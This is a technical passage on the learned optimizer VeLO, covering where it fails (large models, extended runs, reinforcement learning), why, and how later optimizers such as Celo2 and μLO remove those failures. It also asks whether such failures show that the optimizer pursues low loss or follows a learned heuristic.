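VeLO's performance declined gradually with model size on vision transformers, a family of image models. The team trained several sizes on 900 million images and compared VeLO with a version of Adam whose settings researchers had adjusted by hand for over a year. VeLO matched or beat Adam on the smaller models, began to fall behind at about 300 million parameters, and was clearly worse at 650 million. These are failures only by the broad definition, because VeLO still trained the models, but less well than a very strong baseline.

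VeLO had more serious problems with language models. When it trained a model with 100 million parameters on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), many runs diverged. The model's weights and the values passed between its layers kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them precisely enough. The team stabilized training by adding a small penalty for large weights to the loss. VeLO then beat Adafactor, a hand-designed relative of Adam, with small batches but did worse with very large ones.

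The penalty was not enough for a model with 8 billion parameters. In a single run on 160 billion tokens, VeLO was unstable and made less progress per step than an untuned Adafactor, even though VeLO's batches were four times as large.

The 8-billion-parameter run used a very large model and a partly disabled VeLO. The software for the language models made VeLO treat each layer separately, which cut off the signal that its copies normally exchange. This restriction can't fully explain the failure, because in another experiment VeLO worked under the same restriction on a 300-million-parameter language model and did about as well as Adafactor with its best learning rate.

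The team also varied the width of three kinds of small network while keeping everything else the same. In language models, VeLO did better than tuned Adam at every size, and a model of 10 million parameters trained with VeLO beat one of 100 million trained with Adam. For the autoencoder and the image classifier, Adam matched or overtook VeLO as the networks grew. In a separate test on four language models, however, VeLO did take smaller steps as the models became wider, an adjustment that people have to make by hand with ordinary optimizers.

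VeLO did better in a later test. *PyLO* (2025) compared it with Adam on vision transformers of several sizes, in runs of 150,000 steps. VeLO stayed stable at every size and was competitive with Adam. It was also competitive on the language model GPT-2, where another learned optimizer, μLO, did much worse than either VeLO or Adam over long runs.

### Continuing a finished run

People often train a model further after the planned run has ended, perhaps on new data. Metz and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with VeLO. The methods differ in whether VeLO keeps its memory (the running averages and the internal state of its LSTMs) and in how the step counter and planned length are set.

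| Method | Memory | Step counter | Planned length | Result on 620 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive continue | Kept | Runs past the planned end | Unchanged | Worst final loss in 52% of experiments |
| Full reset | Cleared | Back to 0 | Length of the second run | Second worst overall |
| Reset steps | Kept | Back to 0 | Length of the second run | Best of the four in 25% |
| Increase steps | Kept | Continues | Both runs together | Best of the four in 49% |

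Each task lasted 20,000 steps, and the switch came at a random point, on average halfway. For comparison, the team also trained every model in one uninterrupted run. The uninterrupted run beat "increase steps" on only 54% of the tasks, close to an even split. So most of the damage from extending a run disappeared once VeLO had the correct total number of steps.

With naive continuation past the planned last step, the loss tended to climb slowly for the rest of the run. This is no evidence against a goal of low final loss, because the climb came after that step.

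The failure after a full reset is harder to attribute to unfamiliar conditions, because VeLO received a new plan of ordinary length and the only unusual feature of the task was that the model was already partly trained. The loss often jumped at the start and then recovered slowly and only in part. An early jump is compatible with pursuing a low final loss, but an incomplete recovery is a failure even by that standard. VeLO may have lacked information about how good its starting point was, because its loss inputs show whether the loss is rising or falling, not how high it is, and the reset had erased its record of earlier losses.

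Something similar happened when VeLO took over from another optimizer. The team trained an image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then with VeLO for 12,000. The loss jumped as soon as VeLO started, but by the end it was lower than if Adam had continued. Whether this looks like a failure therefore depends on whether one looks at the loss just after the switch or at the end. Oddly, VeLO did better still when it trained the same classifier from random weights for 12,000 steps, so starting from Adam's weights made its result worse.

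### Reinforcement learning

VeLO's meta-training included no reinforcement learning tasks, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on Ant, a standard task in which a network controls a simulated four-legged body and earns more reward the further the body travels to the right. They compared VeLO with Adam under two training methods and gave VeLO several planned training lengths.

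The first method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains one network to control the body and another to predict future rewards. With PPO gradients, VeLO produced an Ant that could walk, but its reward was considerably lower than with Adam at its default settings. The second method used evolution strategies to train only the controlling network. With this method, VeLO never got the Ant to walk, and the Ant stood still as it does before any training.

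These are VeLO's most visible failures, but they are hard to use as evidence about whether it pursues low loss, because both comparisons measure reward. PPO computes its loss from attempts by the current version of the controller, so what the loss measures changes as the controller improves, and an optimizer could lower it and still produce a poor walker. In the second case, the way the gradients were estimated cannot alone explain VeLO's failure, since Adam trained a controller to walk using gradients estimated in the same way.

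VeLO seems to struggle with learning by trial and error rather than with games or control in general. It did about as well as a tuned Adam when it trained a 200-million-parameter model to play 46 Atari games from recorded play. The model learns to predict the next move in a fixed set of recordings, much as a language model predicts the next word.

VeLO's weakness here is known partly because its developers tested for it. Moudgil and colleagues note that earlier work on learned optimizers, apart from VeLO, had not reported how well they generalize to reinforcement learning.

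### Unfamiliar tasks that went well

Many tasks that VeLO had never met caused it no difficulty. Metz and colleagues tested it on:

- NeRF models, which reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs. VeLO beat hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates and was about level with the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a variant of Adam.
- MLP-Mixers, a design for image classifiers that meta-training did not include. The results were about the same or slightly better.
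- Object detection, where the model has to find and label things in a picture. VeLO reached a lower training loss than SGD with the schedule that people normally use for this model.
- Distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. VeLO beat the published baseline at every run length, although the team used larger batches on the longest runs to keep the number of steps within VeLO's range.
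- Translation and speech recognition. On one translation model and two speech models, VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 settings of Adam.

The crystal model belongs on this list as well as among the failures. Its type of network and its scientific data were both new to VeLO, yet VeLO had one of its best results there on shorter runs and one of its worst when the run was too long. The main difference between the two results was the number of steps.

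If failures in new conditions count as evidence that a learned optimizer follows a shaped heuristic, successes in new conditions should count as evidence that it pursues low loss. The successes are weak evidence too, since a heuristic can keep working where the new conditions resemble the old ones. A NeRF model has a new purpose, but its network is an ordinary one of a kind VeLO had trained many times, so the gradients VeLO receives may be familiar.

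### Rising losses and late drops

Some of VeLO's unusual behavior looks more purposeful than its failures do. The loss can rise for part of a run and then drop sharply near the end, as if VeLO were trading a temporarily higher loss for a better final result. To test whether the drop depended on the planned length of the run, Metz and colleagues trained two image classifiers with planned lengths of between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Each time, the drop came just before the planned end.

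The team also found that VeLO's steps grew at the start of a run, shrank rapidly, grew again slowly for much of the run, and shrank at the end. They had not seen the slow growth in any schedule that people use. On some easy tasks, VeLO looked slow because it brought the loss close to zero only at the very end of the run, long after other optimizers had.

A simple rule could produce the late drop without being directed at any goal. Large steps keep the weights bouncing around a low point in the loss, and smaller steps let them settle into it. This is why people use schedules that shrink Adam's steps towards the end of a run, and such a schedule needs only to track how much of the run is complete. VeLO has this information too. The timing of the drop shows that VeLO uses it, but not that VeLO checks whether its updates are working.

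In another experiment, researchers had VeLO train an image classifier but replaced the training loss in its inputs with the validation loss, which measures errors on images that the classifier does not train on. The gradients still came from the training images. The change made little difference until the classifier began to overfit, improving on the training images while getting worse on the others. VeLO's loss inputs then reflected this decline, and it took smaller steps than it did when it received the training loss, so the validation loss rose less. This surprised the researchers, because VeLO had never encountered a validation loss in meta-training.

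The experiment shows that VeLO's loss inputs affect its steps in a sensible direction. This would be expected if VeLO pursued a low value of whatever loss it receives, but also if meta-training had shaped it to take smaller steps whenever the loss stops falling.

Because VeLO reacts to a rising loss on a familiar task, a failure to shrink its steps on unfamiliar tasks should favor the heuristic explanation by a ratio closer to 1.5 to 1 than to 4 to 1, the two invented figures. Applying such a ratio to a real failure would require knowing how VeLO's steps changed as the loss rose, but the accounts of its failures report losses and rewards instead.

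### How the baseline decides

Rezk and colleagues independently tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings. They set VeLO's planned number of steps to either 100% or 75% of what would fit in the allowed time. On Criteo, where the model predicts ad clicks, VeLO reached the training target in 6,088 seconds with the shorter plan and missed it with the longer one. On OGBG, where a graph network predicts molecular properties, VeLO reached the target in 13,215 seconds with the longer plan and missed it with the shorter one. It missed the training targets on the other two tasks with both plans.

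They also compared training losses after a fixed number of steps:

| Task | VeLO | Adam | Best hand-designed optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo (clicks on advertisements) | 0.1229 | 0.1225 | 0.1220 (NAdamW) |
| FastMRI (medical scans) | 0.2804 | 0.2702 | 0.2692 (NAdam) |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.1046 | 0.0470 | 0.0470 (Adam and NAdamW) |
| OGBG (molecules) | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0165 (Adam) |

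VeLO came first only on OGBG. This is surprising because Metz and colleagues had reported VeLO's weakest MLCommons result on that task, where it ranked roughly in the middle of 20 Adam runs with different settings. The two findings may be compatible, because an optimizer with that rank has about an even chance of beating one Adam setting picked at random, and a default setting is a little like a random pick. VeLO's lead was also small. When Rezk and colleagues limited the time instead of the number of steps, VeLO and Adam were almost level, at 0.0164 and 0.0165.

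Both teams also used VeLO to train a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, with different results. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO matched the best Adam run on training loss but did worse on validation data. Rezk and colleagues found that VeLO's training loss was more than twice Adam's, but its validation loss was the lowest of all the optimizers they compared at default settings. The teams used different settings for Adam and different versions of the benchmark, so neither result refutes the other. Whether VeLO fails on ImageNet therefore depends on which comparison and which loss one uses. Only training loss bears on whether VeLO pursued what it was trained for, because its meta-training rewarded low training loss.

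Optimizers can also rank differently when they are compared on speed instead of final loss. In 80,000-step runs on OGBG, Adam reached the benchmark's training target after 47,419 steps and VeLO after 71,649, although VeLO ended with the lower loss. VeLO does worse on speed because it makes much of its progress late in the run.

The two teams disagree about whether OGBG was unfamiliar to VeLO. Metz and colleagues attributed VeLO's poor result on it to the absence of graph networks from meta-training. Rezk and colleagues chose OGBG as one of four tasks close to VeLO's meta-training, because its graph network consists of simple components that VeLO had often trained. If Rezk and colleagues are right, the cases where Adam outperformed VeLO on these tasks are not failures under distribution shift.

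Comparing VeLO with Adam measures how well each optimizer's updates suit the task. Adam beat VeLO on three of the four tasks. If that result showed that VeLO had no goal, it should also show that Adam has one. But Adam is a fixed formula that does not take the loss itself as an input, and few people would describe it as pursuing anything.

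## Why the failures happen

How much a failure shows about a learned optimizer's goals depends on whether the optimizer could have detected and corrected the failure's cause. Researchers have identified several causes, and more than one can affect a single run.

### Slow instability

Consider again a single weight w on a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, where each update with step size α multiplies the weight by (1 − αh). After t steps, the weight is (1 − αh)^t times its starting value. It shrinks towards the bottom of the bowl only if 1 − αh lies between −1 and 1, which means that

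0 < αh < 2

If αh is above 2, the updates overshoot, as in the earlier example. If αh is below 0, each update points uphill. A trained network can produce updates that amount to a negative step size, though nobody would choose one for SGD.

Breaking the condition slightly has almost no effect at first. If αh is 2.001 or −0.001, the weight's distance from the bottom grows by 0.1% a step, so it is about 7 times as large after 2,000 steps and about 500 million times as large after 20,000. Suppose this weight accounts for a millionth of the target model's loss at the start. The loss grows with the square of the distance, so after 2,000 steps the weight contributes about 54 millionths of the original loss, too little to affect the score of a run. By about step 6,900 it contributes as much as the whole original loss. Meta-training on runs of 2,000 steps would do almost nothing to remove such an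 instability.

A real network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the most sharply curved direction limits the step size. An optimizer that was stable on every meta-training task can therefore become unstable on a model with a more sharply curved direction, even if its steps stay the same.

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, extended this condition to updates that combine a learned part with a known one. In the simplest case, the known part is gradient descent with step size α, and the learned part multiplies the gradient by a number p. Together they act as a single step size, α + p, so the weight does not grow if

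−α ≤ p ≤ 2/h − α

With h = 1 and no known part, a p of −0.001 makes the weight grow by 0.1% a step. Adding a known part with α = 0.1 changes the multiplier from 1.001 to 0.901, so the weight shrinks by 9.9% a step, but it also lowers the largest safe p from 2 to 1.9. For a loss with many directions, p becomes a matrix, and the same limits apply to its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its main directions.

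Harrison and colleagues used this result to design an optimizer called STAR. They started from a network with 197 parameters and added a descent term that combines Adam with momentum over several timescales. An extra network output controls the size of this term. During meta-training, a penalty on large values of θ keeps the learned part small, which helps keep the update below the upper limit.

Harrison and colleagues meta-trained STAR and the original network on runs of 2,000 steps. On an image classifier, the original network diverged when the runs continued past that length, while STAR remained stable for nearly two orders of magnitude more steps. Results varied between copies meta-trained from different random seeds. Copies that did badly often did very badly, which Harrison and colleagues attribute to small instabilities that long runs amplify.

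STAR's success is not evidence that the network gained a goal, because the descent term only adds a small downhill push to every update and gives the network no new information about whether its updates are working. A heuristic and a limited pursuer of low loss would be about equally likely to diverge as the original network did, so its divergence doesn't indicate that it lacked a goal. The original network does not receive the loss, and its meta-training did little to discourage an instability that appears only after step 2,000.

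### What short runs reward

An optimizer trained on short runs can also learn to take steps that are too small. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) traced this to a conflict between steep and shallow directions. Each gradient comes from a small batch of data, so it contains noise that makes the weights bounce around in steep directions. Smaller steps reduce the bouncing almost at once, but they also slow progress in shallow directions, and the effect of that slowdown takes much longer to appear.

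A made-up example with two weights shows how large the effect can be. One weight lies in a steep direction (h = 1). It starts at the bottom, but noise shifts the apparent position of the bottom by about 1 at each step. The other lies in a shallow direction (h = 0.01), 10 units from the bottom, and has no noise. The table gives the expected loss for two schedules:

| Schedule | After 10 steps | After 300 steps | After 350 steps |
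|---|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.1 throughout | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Step size 1 for 300 steps, then 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Small steps give a lower loss throughout the first 300 iterations, so a score taken at any point in that period would favour them. But starting with large steps gives a final loss ten times lower.

Wu and colleagues proved that this conflict disappears on simple bowl-shaped losses if there is no noise or if the curvature is the same in every direction. Training a neural network usually involves both noise and very unequal curvatures. When they tuned learning rates for neural networks over 100 steps, the chosen rates were too small by several orders of magnitude. Even when they tuned over up to 1,000 steps, training sometimes became extremely slow.

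Short-horizon bias explains slow progress on long runs, but not divergence. It also fits both readings, because small steps are the right choice for a system that pursues low loss at step 100, and a heuristic trained on 100-step runs would also learn to take them. VeLO should suffer less from this bias, since its developers scored it at the end of complete runs, but Huang and colleagues still describe the meta-training of learned optimizers as biased towards short runs.

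Longer meta-training runs help, but they take a lot of computation and produce poor estimates of how θ should change. Harrison and colleagues explain the poor estimates using a bowl-shaped loss, where the loss after t steps is a polynomial of degree 2t in the numbers that describe a single update. If the optimizer is even slightly unstable, the meta-gradient and its variance both grow without limit as runs get longer. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues described the same growth in 2018. In a test with two weights, meta-training with a well-chosen descent term came close to the best result in under 1,000 updates, while with badly chosen terms it needed up to 100 times as many or failed.

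Huang and colleagues describe the problem on real networks as an accumulation of errors. An error in one update affects the target model's weights at every later step, so late steps are more likely to diverge than early ones. A diverging run produces large, noisy meta-gradients, which distort the running averages that the outer loop uses to adjust θ. This distortion can last even if the loss recovers.

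Learned optimizers also get less practice on late steps, where long-run failures occur. Meta-training runs usually start from random weights, so all of them include early steps, but only long runs reach late ones. Huang and colleagues tried starting many runs from partly trained models instead. With no other change, this made meta-training unstable, and the resulting optimizer did poorly when it trained a language model. This difference in practice is a reason to expect late failures whether meta-training produces a heuristic or a limited pursuer of low loss.

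### Inputs outside the familiar range

When a run continues past its planned end, VeLO's inputs take values that they never had in meta-training. Metz and colleagues encode the progress of a run in nine inputs of the form

tanh(10 × (t/T − s))

where t is the current step, T is the planned number of steps, and s is one of nine fixed values between 0.03 and 1.1. The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. During a planned run, the input with s = 1 rises from −1 to 0, and the input with s = 1.1 never goes above −0.76. If a user plans 1,000 steps and continues to 1,200, these inputs reach 0.96 and 0.76.

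No meta-training run went past its planned end, so VeLO's response to the input values that occur after that point is a by-product of what it learned about other values. An optimizer that pursued low loss might do better by ignoring an input that made no sense, but it would first have to recognize the problem.

Other inputs can lose information on a strange run. VeLO's LSTM receives summaries of the gradients on a logarithmic scale, which Metz and colleagues cut off at −5 and 5. Any summary larger than about 15 gives an input of 5, so the LSTM cannot distinguish 15 from 15,000. The limit keeps the inputs in a familiar range but hides how severe a divergence has become.

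Starting weights can be unfamiliar too. VeLO's meta-training always began with random weights, and the loss jumped when VeLO took over a partly trained model. The likely cause is its learned schedule, in which steps grow quickly at the start of a run. This does little harm to a random network but can undo much of what a trained one has learned. The schedule looks like a fixed opening routine, which would be a heuristic. The jump is only slight evidence for a heuristic, though, because an optimizer that pursued low loss might make the same mistake if it had only ever started from random weights.

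### Growing weights in language models

VeLO diverged on language models because the weights and activations (the values that layers pass to one another) grew too large for the computer to represent precisely. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 still gives 1,000. About 20% of VeLO's meta-training tasks had already used low-precision arithmetic. Metz and colleagues think the weights and activations probably grew so large because the language models were much larger than the models in meta-training.

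VeLO's design may have contributed. It scales each update in proportion to the overall size of the tensor's weights, so if the weights double and the network's outputs stay the same, the update still doubles. These language models also contained layers that rescale activations, which can make the loss insensitive to the size of some weights. The gradient then has no component that would make those weights larger or smaller, so updates that follow it are at right angles to the current weights.

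Such updates still make the weights grow. If each update is 1% as long as the weights and at right angles to them, Pythagoras's theorem gives a growth factor of

√(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 1.00005

per step. The weights then become 2.7 times as large in 20,000 steps, but about 22,000 times as large in 200,000. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how growth that is harmless in most of VeLO's meta-training runs could become serious in a much longer one.

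VeLO receives the average and the spread of each tensor's weights, so it had some information about how the weights were growing. But the loss may have shown little sign of trouble before the numbers became too large. To prevent the failure, VeLO would have had to predict that larger weights would cause trouble later. An optimizer that pursued low loss but couldn't predict this would also have failed.

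The penalty on large weights changed VeLO's gradients and made growth in the weights raise the objective immediately, so its success fits this explanation. But its success does not show that VeLO was pursuing low loss all along, because a simple rule that follows the gradient would also respond to the penalty.

### A warning that did not prevent divergence

VeLO sometimes diverged even though its loss inputs could have revealed the problem. It probably does not ignore these inputs in general, since changing them in the experiment with the validation loss changed the size of its steps. VeLO may have learned to use them on ordinary runs but never learned to correct a run that was diverging.

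Learned optimizers may have had few chances to learn to recover from divergence during meta-training, because few runs diverge once an optimizer works well on its training tasks. VeLO's meta-training also scaled every task's meta-gradient to the same length, so a run that ended with a very high loss had no more influence on θ than one that ended with a loss slightly higher than it could have been.

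The signal can also be hard to read. In an example from Metz and colleagues, the inputs that track the loss over the shortest periods hover around 0 because noise between batches hides the trend. An input that covers a much longer period stays near −1 for almost the whole run, even after the loss has levelled off. A slow rise might therefore take a long time to show clearly.

Even an optimizer that reads the signal correctly might choose a remedy that does not work. Shrinking the steps is the response VeLO showed in the validation-loss experiment, but whether it helps depends on the kind of instability. In the single-weight example with h = 1:

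| Cause of the growth | Step size | Multiplier per step | Multiplier after halving the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshooting | 2.001 | −1.001 | −0.0005 |
| Moving uphill | −0.001 | 1.001 | 1.0005 |

Halving the step size stops the overshooting almost immediately, but it only slows the uphill movement. After 20,000 steps, the weight would still be about 22,000 times as large as at the start. Smaller steps would also slow the growth of weights in a language model without reversing it. An optimizer might therefore respond to a rising loss by taking smaller steps, which is the right response on most runs, and still diverge.

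The failures are better explained by an ability VeLO was never trained in than by a signal it didn't use, but this only partly defends the idea that VeLO pursues low loss. VeLO can respond to a worsening loss, and it can take smaller steps. If it pursued low loss, we would expect it to take smaller steps when the loss rose on an unfamiliar model too, at least when its updates were overshooting. If it didn't, that would favour the view that it follows a heuristic. If its steps shrank but the loss still rose, the problem would more likely be that smaller steps were the wrong remedy.

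### Reinforcement learning

In most of VeLO's meta-training tasks, the target model learned from a fixed dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own data by acting. When the controller of the simulated Ant changes, the Ant reaches different positions and falls in different ways, so the next gradients come from different data. The gradients are also noisy, because the same controller can earn different rewards on different attempts.

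VeLO's running averages may be poorly suited to training the Ant controller. The slowest one averages gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps, and many of those gradients may come from earlier versions of the controller. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Adam also uses running averages and trained the Ant much better.

For PPO, one of the two training methods in the Ant experiment, there is a further difficulty. PPO doesn't directly minimize the negative of the reward. It minimizes a substitute, called a surrogate loss, whose main part is

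−average of min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

Here A, the advantage, measures how much better an action turned out than a second network predicted. The ratio r is the action's probability under the current controller divided by its probability under the controller that collected the data. The clip function keeps r close to 1, often between 0.8 and 1.2, to discourage the controller from changing too much at once.

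At the start of each round of training, the two controllers are identical, so r is 1 for every action and this part of the loss is the negative of the average advantage. Many versions of PPO shift the advantages so that they average 0. The surrogate loss then starts each round at 0, whether or not the Ant can walk.

The full PPO loss usually also includes the second network's prediction error, which can rise as the Ant improves. If this network's predictions are always off by 10%, an increase in the true reward from 100 to 1,000 raises the squared error from 100 to 10,000. A rule that took smaller steps whenever the loss rose would then slow training down just when it was going well.

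The Ant's low reward therefore does not show whether VeLO failed to lower the PPO loss.

The result with evolution strategies, the other training method, is stronger evidence of failure because that method works on the reward directly. VeLO's Ant only stood still, which Metz and colleagues describe as a local minimum, a point from which small changes bring no improvement. An optimizer that pursued low loss could get stuck there if it only had information about nearby changes. Adam succeeded, so VeLO failed to lower the loss where another optimizer could, but this does not show whether VeLO lacked the goal of low loss or had that goal and got stuck.

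### Inside the network

Researchers can also examine how a learned optimizer computes its updates. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) meta-trained a separate optimizer on each of four small tasks: fitting straight-line relationships, finding the lowest point of a curved valley, separating two groups of points, and classifying handwritten digits. Each optimizer was a network with a memory, like VeLO's LSTM, and its only input was the gradient. On average, each one beat carefully tuned versions of momentum, RMSProp (a relative of Adam) and Adam on the task it was trained on.

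The researchers drew each optimizer's behaviour at a given moment as a curve, with the gradient on one axis and the resulting update on the other. A steeper curve means a larger effective step size. By following how the curve changed with the network's memory, they found several familiar techniques:

- **Momentum.** Past gradients shift the whole curve up or down, so the weight keeps moving in its earlier direction.
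- **Gradient clipping.** The curve flattens for large gradients, which prevents a single extreme gradient from causing a huge update.
- **Step-size schedules.** In two of the optimizers, the step size rises and then falls even if every gradient is zero.
- **Step-size adaptation.** After several large gradients in a row, the network moves into a state in which the curve is less steep, so its steps become smaller.

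The schedules are the clearest evidence for a shaped heuristic. They run without any input, so they cannot depend on whether the updates are lowering the loss. Step-size adaptation does use feedback, as a thermostat does, but it responds to large gradients, which are often a sign of trouble, rather than to the loss itself. RMSProp makes a similar adjustment with a fixed formula.

One optimizer for the straight-line task had learned ordinary momentum, with the settings a person would get by tuning it as well as possible. When the researchers ran only the part of the network responsible for momentum, it behaved almost exactly like the full optimizer. A separate process of pursuing low loss could therefore explain very little of the optimizer's behavior. With more meta-training, however, the optimizer began to outperform momentum.

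These techniques also help explain why learned optimizers break down on new tasks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the techniques in each optimizer were tuned to the task it was trained on. For example, the optimizer trained on the curved valley relied on clipping much more than the one trained to fit straight lines, whose gradients mostly stayed in the range where the update is proportional to the gradient. A threshold or schedule that suits one task can be wrong for another, so an optimizer can fail on a new task without any change in its goal.

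Finding such parts does not rule out a goal, because any system that pursues a goal must be made of parts that do not. The test is whether the parts work together in a way that depends on lowering the loss. Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they lack a complete picture of how the techniques combine. Their optimizers also did not receive the loss as an input, so they could not have learned to respond to a rising loss as VeLO does.

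VeLO is harder to analyse because its LSTM has 512 units and builds the small update network for each tensor by blending a set of stored networks. Metz and colleagues recorded the LSTM's outputs on about 100 tasks and found that similar tasks tended to produce similar outputs. This suggests that VeLO adjusts its update rule to the kind of task, so it may treat an unfamiliar task like the familiar ones it most resembles. The outputs also changed during a run, but the recordings do not show whether this was because the loss had stopped falling or only because the run had reached a later stage.

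## Experiments that remove the failures

If a learned optimizer fails because of one feature of its design or training, changing that feature should reduce the failure. A failure that occurs because the optimizer does not pursue low loss should instead persist through any change that brings it no closer to doing so. STAR's added descent term was an early repair that tested this. Researchers have since made many more repairs, and several of VeLO's best-known failures have shrunk or disappeared in newer optimizers. Most of these researchers wanted to build a better optimizer rather than diagnose the failures, so they often changed several things at once.

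### Taking the step size away from the network

VeLO sets its own step sizes. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues moved away from this design in *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (2025) by training the update rule and step-size schedule of their optimizer, Celo, separately. Celo2, which followed in February 2026, has no learned schedule, and the user chooses the step size. Moudgil and colleagues blame the learned schedule for Celo's failure on large tasks.

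For each tensor, Celo2's network produces an update Δ, and the weights change as follows:

new weights = old weights − η × Δ / RMS(Δ)

RMS(Δ) is the root mean square of the entries in Δ, a measure of their typical size. After the division, every update has an RMS of exactly η, the user's step size, whatever the size of the network's output. The network has two layers of eight units and is somewhat larger than the 197-parameter design it is based on. The older design took the number of steps so far as an input. Celo2 does not, so a long run cannot give it step counts outside the range seen in training.

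Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on four tiny image classifiers, using pictures shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. They then tested it on much larger tasks:

| Task | Distance from meta-training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer on ImageNet, 50,000 steps | Runs 25 times longer | Reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps |
| Language model with 1.3 billion parameters | Model a million times larger | Stable, and better than tuned AdamW |
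| Three Atari games | No reinforcement learning in meta-training | Level with tuned AdamW, while VeLO stagnated at a much lower score |

AdamW is a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The first result is striking because VeLO's meta-training included vision transformers and ImageNet models, and Celo2's included neither.

Part of Celo2's stability is a matter of arithmetic. In the earlier single-weight examples, the updates grew along with the weight. Celo2's updates cannot grow this way. In the 50,000-step run, η peaked at 0.000046 and averaged about half of that, so the weights in a tensor could move by a typical distance of at most

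50,000 × 0.000023 = 1.15

over the whole run, even if every update pointed uphill. A shift of that size could still ruin a model, whose weights usually start much closer to zero, but it rules out runaway growth. The fact that the weights stayed finite is therefore almost no evidence about what Celo2 pursues. The low loss at the end is better evidence, because it shows that the updates pointed in useful directions.

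VeLO's language-model runs had broken down when weights and activations grew too large for the computer's precision. Moudgil and colleagues also protected Celo2 by using higher-precision arithmetic for their language models, specifically to separate such problems from problems with the optimizer, and by adding weight decay, which counteracts weight growth. When they tried lower precision on the vision transformer, they saw no instability.

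Another protection, orthogonalization, comes from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. The update to a weight matrix usually changes the layer's response strongly for some patterns of input and barely at all for others. Orthogonalization makes these changes nearly equal in strength. One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of a learned network instead of ordinary momentum, which is a running average of gradients. When each trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final validation losses were nearly equal, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Much of Celo2's success with language models may therefore come from parts that people designed.

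### Right direction, wrong step size?

Celo2's success suggests that the earlier rules failed because their steps were in the right direction but of the wrong size. If so, they failed like the light-seeking machine that overshoots its target, and their failures are easy to reconcile with pursuing low loss.

Moudgil and colleagues tested this explanation by training a 30-million-parameter language model with several variants of Celo2-base, a version without orthogonalization. They tuned the step size separately for each variant.

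| Variant | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 3.961 |
| Outputs normalized only when training the language model | 3.992 |
| Outputs normalized in meta-training too | 3.812 |
| Outputs normalized in meta-training too, but no task augmentation | 4.417 |

Normalizing divides each tensor's update by RMS(Δ), which changes its size but not its direction. Normalizing the old rule's outputs raised the loss slightly, from 3.961 to 3.992, which suggests that size was not the only problem. The loss fell to 3.812 only when the rule had also been trained with normalization.

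The variants that scored 3.992 and 3.812 normalize their outputs the same way when training the language model. They differ in θ, the parameters that meta-training produced, and so in the directions they choose within each tensor. The gap of 0.18 therefore comes mainly from direction, and it means the better model gave the correct next token about 20% more probability on average. A likely reason for the gap is that a rule meta-trained with raw outputs can improve its score by fitting its step sizes to four small tasks. Normalization during meta-training removes that option, so the rule has to find better directions to improve its score.

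This does not prove that the old directions were bad, because normalization also changes the relative sizes of the updates to different tensors. Suppose a rule makes an update of size 3 to one tensor and size 1 to another. Normalizing makes the sizes equal, so the update to the whole model points in a new direction even though neither tensor's update does. The old rule's performance may have depended on the 3-to-1 ratio. Training had fitted the sizes and directions together, so replacing the sizes afterwards could make the directions work less well.

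Two further results count against the explanation that the trouble is only an occasional oversized step. Moudgil and colleagues tried shrinking large updates and leaving small ones alone, which should help if that explanation is right. The loss was 4.084, worse than with raw outputs, though another threshold might have done better. Orthogonalization, which changes the direction of a matrix's update, did improve training on GPT-2 when added to an already trained rule, and the improvement was larger when the rule had been trained with it.

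The simple explanation, that the step size was badly chosen, is still partly right. Even the rule with raw outputs trained the language model to a reasonable loss after a person tuned its step size. A bad step size may explain why some learned optimizers diverge, while update direction explains much of the difference between the ones that don't.

Task augmentation mattered more than normalization in this experiment. At the start of a meta-training run, it multiplies the target model's weights by a random factor, typically between 0.001 and 1,000, and compensates for the change elsewhere in the model. This exposes the optimizer to gradients of very different sizes. Without augmentation, the loss was 0.6 higher. More varied training would be expected to help an adaptation-executer, which works where the present resembles the past, but it would also help a limited pursuer of low loss.

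### Scaling rules for wider models

Thérien and colleagues identified a reason why learned optimizers fail on wide models, which have many units in each layer, and it has little to do with learning. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every input is about 1 and an update changes every weight by 0.001 in the same direction. In a layer with 128 inputs, the sum changes by about 0.128. With 8,192 inputs, it changes by about 8.2, which can be enough to disrupt the whole network.

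Their optimizer, μLO, divides the updates to a hidden layer by its number of inputs, which cancels this effect. It also adjusts the model's starting weights and the scale of its output layer. Researchers had already derived such rules for SGD and Adam, and Thérien and colleagues did the same for two learned designs, the small network described earlier and VeLO's.

The experiment isolates the cause unusually well because, for each design, the team meta-trained one optimizer with the scaling rules and one without, on the same tasks and with the same amount of computation. The tasks were to train image classifiers up to 1,024 units wide for 1,000 steps. On wider classifiers, the small-network optimizer without the rules diverged above 2,048 units, while the version with the rules reached a lower loss as the width increased.

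| Optimizer | Average rank among six, on the widest models after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Small network with scaling rules (μLO) | 1.6 |
| VeLO's design with scaling rules | 2.0 |
| Adam with scaling rules | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 3.8 |
| Small network without scaling rules | 5.2 |
| VeLO's design without scaling rules | 5.8 |

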